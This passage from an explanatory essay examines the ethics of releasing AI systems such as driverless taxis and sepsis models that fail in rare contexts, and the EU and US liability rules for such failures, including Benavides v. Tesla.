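Waymo's record in Austin is mixed by these standards. The company monitored its cars and changed the software, but it kept operating them at school times while violations continued. Koopman suggested safety drivers or bus-tracking apps as other ways to contain the risk.

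However, some people's discomfort with experiments may be misplaced. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, and *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes their main result. People often approved of giving everyone either of two untested policies but disapproved of a randomized experiment to compare them, even when they had no reason to prefer one to the other.

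Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute this in *Experimentation Aversion*, arguing that people don't dislike an experiment more than they dislike the worse of its two options. If half the public hates only policy A and the other half hates only policy B, each policy has 50% approval, but everyone has a reason to dislike an experiment comparing them. In their corrected analysis of seven of the original nine scenarios, the effect disappeared in all seven. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) addressed this dispute in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* and concluded that people do object to some experiments whose options they approve of.

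A small monitored release isn't worse than giving everyone the same untested system just because it looks more like an experiment. But Meyer's finding doesn't justify releasing the system in the first place, because everyone in those studies was going to get either A or B, while the 10,000 people in the rare context would be safer if the developer didn't release it.

### Who can consent?

Users are the easiest people to ask for consent, because a developer can offer a new version to those who opt in and let them switch back. But the *Belmont Report* requires that people understand the relevant information, and a user who reads a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't learn that the system fails far more often for people like them. Often the developer doesn't know this either. Consent is also a weak safeguard for a person in a manic episode, who may sincerely want the assistant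 to agree with a dangerous plan.

Patients depend on the hospital's choice. A doctor can explain an AI's advice about an operation and ask whether the patient wants it considered. That is harder with a sepsis model, which scores patients automatically, including some who are too ill to answer. Where there is time to ask, doctors could use an approach that Rethinking Clinical Trials drew from a discussion of Meyer's work. The doctor admits that nobody knows which option is better and asks whether the patient would help find out. A hospital could also say whether it has tested the model on similar patients.

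Third parties can't realistically give individual consent. A taxi company can't find everyone who might cross the road, and if it could, one refusal would keep the cars off the street. Van de Poel calls instead for approval by a democratically legitimate body. He recognizes that this could let a majority sacrifice a minority, and here the 10,000 would have only 0.1% of the votes. His other conditions therefore give the people affected some influence over the experiment, a way to withdraw from it and a fair share of its benefits.

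Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests asking who makes the decision, who benefits and who is exposed to the risk, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. A passenger in a driverless taxi is exposed but also benefits and chose to ride, while a child at a bus stop may only be exposed. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the same three roles to AI, including driverless taxis, and warn that people with no say in such decisions risk domination by those who make them.

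Pedestrians can't realistically avoid the risk by staying off the street, so in practice someone has to take the cars off the road. It therefore matters a great deal to third parties whether someone who represents them can stop the system, as California's regulator could and Austin's school district couldn't.

### What delay costs

The case for early release is strong when the benefit is real. In the example, a year's delay leads to 100 deaths. Nobody can identify these people afterward, and no regulator will have to explain their deaths, but they matter as much as the two people the system would kill. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to ignore people in rare contexts just because they are hard to see should also object to ignoring the victims of delay.

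Delaying a system's release may not help people in rare contexts. If nobody knows that a context exists, another year of testing may not reveal it. Some faults also appear only at scale, like the backlog of requests that stranded Waymo's cars during San Francisco's power cut. Developers learn about these faults mostly through use, so postponing the release also postpones the fix. People in rare contexts aren't necessarily safe now either, since human drivers also hit wheelchair users and doctors also miss unusual illnesses.

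Van de Poel describes a related problem, the control dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change but nobody knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people may depend on it too much to change it easily. Gradual release is a reasonable response because it reveals some of the effects while the developer can still act on them.

But this argument applies to only some products. It requires good evidence for the 100 lives, and the developer usually supplies that estimate and profits from a high one. If a coding assistant is delayed by a week, users lose some time, but probably no one dies. Even for cars, delay causes no extra deaths while something else, such as a shortage of vehicles, is holding up the release.

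The argument is also weaker when the developer already knows about the context. An afternoon of closed-course tests adds little delay, and the developer can often run them while other work continues. The harm from delay is a reason not to withhold the system from everyone, but it doesn't count against withholding it only from the 10,000.

### Leaving people out at first

If the developer can release the system to the 10 million without exposing the 10,000 to it, the release prevents 100 deaths and adds none. On every view discussed here, that is better than releasing the system everywhere with the fault. At first, it leaves the 10,000 no worse off than if there were no release.

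Leaving some people out causes trouble later if it becomes permanent. Chien and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, whom researchers have historically left out of vaccine trials because of possible harm to the fetus and legal complications. As a result, women and their babies have often gone without protection against dangerous infections. Zika, for example, usually causes no symptoms in adults but can cause severe birth defects. Similarly, patients in hospitals without prediction models miss out on the benefits.

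Whether to include a group early depends on how much it could gain. Suppose a corrected system would lower the 10,000 people's annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000, as it does for everyone else, saving 0.1 lives a year among them. If early inclusion means one year with the fault, which causes 2 deaths, and a working system after that, the working system would need 20 years to save as many lives as the fault took. Leaving the group out is better for them unless the fix would otherwise take more than two decades.

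The answer changes if the system treats a disease that is common in the group. If a corrected version would save 10 of them a year, risking the same 2 lives is worthwhile if it brings that version about ten weeks sooner. Members of the group might reasonably ask to join early, with close supervision, and the developer shouldn't assume that keeping them out protects them.

Exclusion works only if the developer can recognize the group. An acne service can easily set a minimum age. But cars that can't recognize people who move their wheelchairs backward would have to stay off most streets to avoid them. If the cars could recognize these people, there might be no fault to worry about. The developer can usually exclude third parties only by avoiding particular places and times. A temporary exclusion also needs a review date and money for the missing tests, because a group of 10,000 people is unlikely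 to be a profitable market.

### What the views have in common

These views support many of the same duties. Inexpensive tests before release save lives however harms are counted, and a developer that runs them can't claim it didn't know who was at risk. Telling people about a known weakness lets some of them avoid it. Where they can't, the developer should be able to withdraw the system from their setting without shutting it down everywhere. Contractualists and Hansson have direct reasons to require the developer to compensate people who are harmed and to make sure the group gets the corrected system. Utilitarians have a more practical reason, since a developer that pays for the harm has more incentive to prevent it.

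The views still conflict when protecting the few would cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the developer can't keep the 10,000 people in the rare context away from the system, and can fix the fault only by delaying release for ten weeks, which would lead to 19 deaths. Without the delay, the fault would last a year and kill 2 people. Utilitarians would release now, as would ex post contractualists who break ties by counting lives. Only those who hold the ex ante view would wait, because the fault adds 20 in 100,000 to the risk of each person in the rare context, about a hundred times what the delay adds for anyone else.

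It is hard to defend letting 19 people die to prevent 2 deaths. But those who benefit from the early release would owe the 10,000 people a lot, and they could easily afford to pay $2 each for the year.

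## Who pays under the law when a system harms someone in a rare context?

Most people in a rare context will never receive $2,000 a year for accepting extra risk. They get money only if they are injured and the law makes someone pay. Suppose a driverless taxi in the European Union fails to recognize a woman who is pushing her wheelchair backward, and hits her, breaking her leg. One company operates the taxi, and another develops and updates its driving software.

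The taxi's motor insurer would probably pay her first, because EU countries require vehicles to be insured against injuries to other people. It is harder to say whether the developer, the only company that can fix the fault, would end up paying. The main EU rules on this are in the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). They let her sue the developer, or let an insurer that has already paid her take over her claim.

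The directive replaces rules from 1985. It covers products released after December 8, 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Earlier products stay under the old rules. But a substantial modification counts as a new release, even if it results from an AI system's continuous learning, so a big enough update could probably bring an older driving system under the new rules.

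The woman has to show that the product was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, but information doesn't, so there is some doubt about whether chat assistants are covered. If an assistant gives a suicidal user a crisis number that doesn't work, a court would have to decide whether the number is bad information or the assistant is defective software.

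### Was the system defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is based on what the public can expect rather than on this particular woman's expectations. The public surely expects a car not to hit someone who is crossing in plain view, however she moves. But the developer could reply that no driver recognizes everything and that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The directive doesn't explain how to weigh a good average against a serious fault in one context, so courts will have to decide.

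It does list circumstances that a court must consider, including the specific needs of the product's intended users. That would help a disabled passenger more than a disabled pedestrian, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the woman's lawyers could still raise her needs.

Another factor is how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. The developer therefore can't blame the training process for a fault that no engineer intended. It can't rely on a warning either, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

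If the developer fixes the fault after the accident, the update alone doesn't prove that the old version was defective. Similarly, American federal courts generally don't allow evidence of later repairs to prove a defect. This makes sense for systems that learn from deployment, because a developer might delay a fix if it feared that any update would be treated as proof of a defect.

A different provision matters when a hospital's model misses a patient's sepsis. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must consider its failure to do so. But a model that everyone knows will catch only 60% of cases isn't necessarily defective because it missed one.

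### Who has to prove it?

The injured person has the burden of proof, which would be nearly impossible to meet if she had to explain a neural network. Under the directive, once her evidence makes her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.

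If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused her injury. The court then presumes the rest. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

This should help a lot when the model is complicated, but less when nobody has collected data on the context. The developer has to hand over and organize the evidence it has, but it may have no records of anyone who moves as she does, so her lawyers might need to pay for their own tests. If the system failed in three of twenty staged crossings, that would be persuasive evidence. The tests would be affordable in a case over a serious injury, though perhaps not a minor one.

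### Was the risk knowable?

Under the development risk defense, a developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the developer's own knowledge, so a developer that never looked can't plead ignorance. The defense looks weak here because wheelchair users and disability groups know that some people move this way, and a few closed-course tests could have revealed the fault. It is more plausible for something like a backlog that forms only when hundreds of cars send requests for help at once, although even then an engineer could have calculated the delay.

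Under the preamble, knowledge counts if it was available at any time while the product was within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. So if a researcher publishes a paper about the fault two years after release, a developer that can still update the system should find it much harder to argue that nobody could have discovered the fault.

The directive also limits the defense that a product was safe at first and became defective later. A manufacturer can't use that defense if the fault comes from software within its control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Waymo's school bus fault, which the company traced to a software release, is the sort of case this rule covers. A developer can still use the development risk defense for an update, but would have to prove that the new fault was undiscoverable.

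### Who is liable, and where?

The software developer and the company that built its software into the car both count as manufacturers, and each can be liable for the full amount. If the product was defective, they would owe her no less because a remote assistant from a third company had also wrongly told the taxi to proceed. Her own carelessness could reduce what they owe. The companies' contracts with each other can't limit her claim.

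A directive binds companies only through national laws, which every member state must have in place by December 9, 2026 (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). In August 2026, Reed Smith found that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, the woman may have to rely on older national law.

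The new rules will also differ somewhat between countries. Germany keeps the development risk defense for most products, while Finland plans to continue its long-standing practice of excluding it, so a developer there would pay even for a fault that could not have been discovered. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier to show that proof is too difficult. The directive generally forbids stricter or looser national rules, so courts may have to decide whether that wording is allowed.

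### What the AI Act adds

The Product Liability Directive applies after an injury, whereas the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent some injuries. The Act covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Four of its duties for "high-risk" systems are directly relevant to rare contexts.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Gap for people in rare contexts |
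|---|---|---|
| Suitable data (Article 10) | Account for the place, setting and behavior in which people will use the system | The intended purpose limits how much is required |
| Feedback loops (Article 15) | If the system keeps learning, reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs | People who never appear in the data are outside the loop |
| Real-world tests (Articles 60 and 61) | Get informed consent from participants and let them withdraw | These rules are for tests before release, not for learning afterwards |
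| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life | There is no minimum number of cases for each group |

Article 10 would help a rural hospital, because a developer that sells to such hospitals couldn't assume that data from a large academic center was good enough. Under the consent rule, a developer that tests a system on 500 people before release needs their consent, but the rule doesn't require consent from the next 500 if the developer releases the system and learns from them.

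Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules, so they would do little for the woman in the wheelchair. They can apply to medical AI, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into products (Leaseurope, 2026).

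The delay in applying the AI Act's duties affects compensation as well as prevention. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient who shows that a developer broke a mandatory safety rule can get a presumption that the product was defective. Until the AI Act's duties apply, she can't use a breach of them to get that presumption.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

In the United States, the rules come mostly from state law. To win a negligence claim, someone injured by an AI system would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

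In the earlier invented example, 20 people who moved their wheelchairs backward suffered 0.4 serious injuries a year, and $100,000 of tests and retraining would prevent 90% of them. If each injury causes a $1 million loss, the tests and retraining would prevent $360,000 of harm a year, so skipping them is negligent under Hand's formula. If only one person moved this way, they would prevent $18,000 of harm a year, or $90,000 over five years, and skipping them might not be negligent, even though that person's own risk is the same in both cases. People in rarer situations therefore get less protection under the formula, unless one precaution protects many rare groups at once.

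Product liability claims concern the product rather than the developer's conduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) describes two tests that Florida courts use for a defective product. The first is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and whether omitting that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Rarity can cause the same problem for the second test as for Hand's formula. Florida also judges a product by what was known when it was made, which is awkward for a car whose software changes every month.

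### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict so far over a bystander's death came under Florida's rules. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit, and dropped his phone. While he reached for it, the car ran through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

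The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains why the case went to a jury. Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, only on highways and limited-access roads. Yet the car let McGee switch the system on while driving on Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road where pedestrians often walked. The system detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but gave no audible warning and didn't brake. In three months it had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

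McGee admitted that driving safely was his job, but Judge Beth Bloom held that a jury could still find Autopilot's design partly to blame, because it let drivers rely on the system where Tesla knew it was unlikely to work. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

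Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. Electrek reports that a group of state attorneys general supports Tesla. If the appeals court upheld liability but accepted their proposal to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, Tesla would owe about $170 million instead of $243 million.

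In its brief for Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads was not standard in the industry. It warns that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding others. That worry is reasonable for features that save lives, but it is a weaker defense of this design because Tesla had already decided which roads were suitable and specified them in the manual. So the jury didn't have to expect Tesla to foresee an obscure situation, and the verdict is little guide to what a jury would do about a context that nobody had identified.

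Bystanders have one legal advantage over users, which is that a user's fault doesn't bar a bystander's claim. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states, a driver who was 67% to blame for his own injury would get nothing from Tesla. Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so McGee's fault reduced Tesla's share but didn't bar their claims. Under the EU directive, his fault wouldn't have reduced Tesla's liability to them at all, though European courts usually award much less.

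### Advance approval and recalls

For medical AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some model changes before the developer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes each planned change, how it will retrain and test the model, what results the changed model must achieve, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can release changes that follow it without a new application. A plan can allow different versions for different hospitals.

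This could considerably shorten the wait for a fix. But the developer must describe the changes in advance, so a plan is better suited to routine retraining than to unexpected problems in a rare context. The plan should also set separate requirements for the groups that matter, since average accuracy can hide a decline in one of them.

FDA approval can also affect who pays. For devices that go through the agency's most demanding review, federal law blocks many state-law claims about design. Most AI devices go through less demanding reviews, which usually leave patients free to sue.

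An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell owners and fix it for free through a recall, but people the defect has already hurt get no compensation from the recall. A recall also starts only after someone has recognized the problem, and violations can continue after the supposed fix, as they did with Waymo and the school buses. In an EU lawsuit, a court can consider a recall but can't presume from it that the product was defective.

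### Does liability make developers test rare contexts?

Liability gives a developer a fairly good reason to fix a rare fault it knows about. In the wheelchair example, suppose only one injury in four leads to a payment, because some people never learn what caused the accident, can't afford to sue, or lose in court. Fixing the fault then saves the developer $90,000 a year in expected payouts, so the $100,000 repair pays for itself in a little over a year.

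Liability gives a developer much less reason to search for unknown faults than to fix known ones. Suppose the developer could test 1,000 contexts for $20,000 each, and ten of them had a fault like this one. The tests and fixes would cost $21 million and prevent 3.6 serious injuries a year. A developer that paid for every injury would save that much in about six years. One that paid for a quarter of them would need about 23 years, and it would have replaced the system by then.

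Punitive damages can make up for injuries the developer never pays for. If one injured person in four wins compensation, the developer would have to pay that person four times her loss to bear the full cost of the harm. The limit the attorneys general proposed in *Benavides* would allow that total, with punitive damages of up to three times compensation. But juries award punitive damages for especially bad conduct, not for failing to search for unknown faults, and few European courts award them.

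Most cases also end before a jury decides them. Fortune (2025) reports that courts often dismiss crash suits against Tesla or the company settles them. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire truck parked across a freeway at an earlier accident scene, killing the driver and injuring his brother. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that the terms are confidential. A settlement can pay the family sooner, but other developers and road users learn less about a situation any of them could face than they would from a trial.

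Contracts can make the wrong party pay. A developer might require a hospital to check a model on its own patients and to reimburse the developer for any claims. Some of this makes sense, because a hospital knows how it records emergency visits and the developer may not. But a rural hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year can't measure the model's failure rate or retrain the model. In the EU, such a contract can't reduce what the developer owes an injured patient, but it can let the developer recover the money from the hospital. Reed Smith advises companies to review these terms.

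An insurer could charge less to a developer that tests its system well in rare contexts, but it would have very few past claims from which to set the price. If testing doesn't lower the premium, the developer saves little by doing it. Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered wording that excludes injuries caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The exclusion wouldn't normally affect motor insurance, but it could affect a company that builds a chat assistant.

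A rich company without insurance has more reason to be careful than an insured one, because it pays every claim itself. A small uninsured company may go bankrupt after a single large claim and leave the injured person with nothing. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to.

Regulators can sometimes harm a company's business more, and faster, than any lawsuit could. California banned Waymo from its freeways, although there was no injury for a court to compensate.
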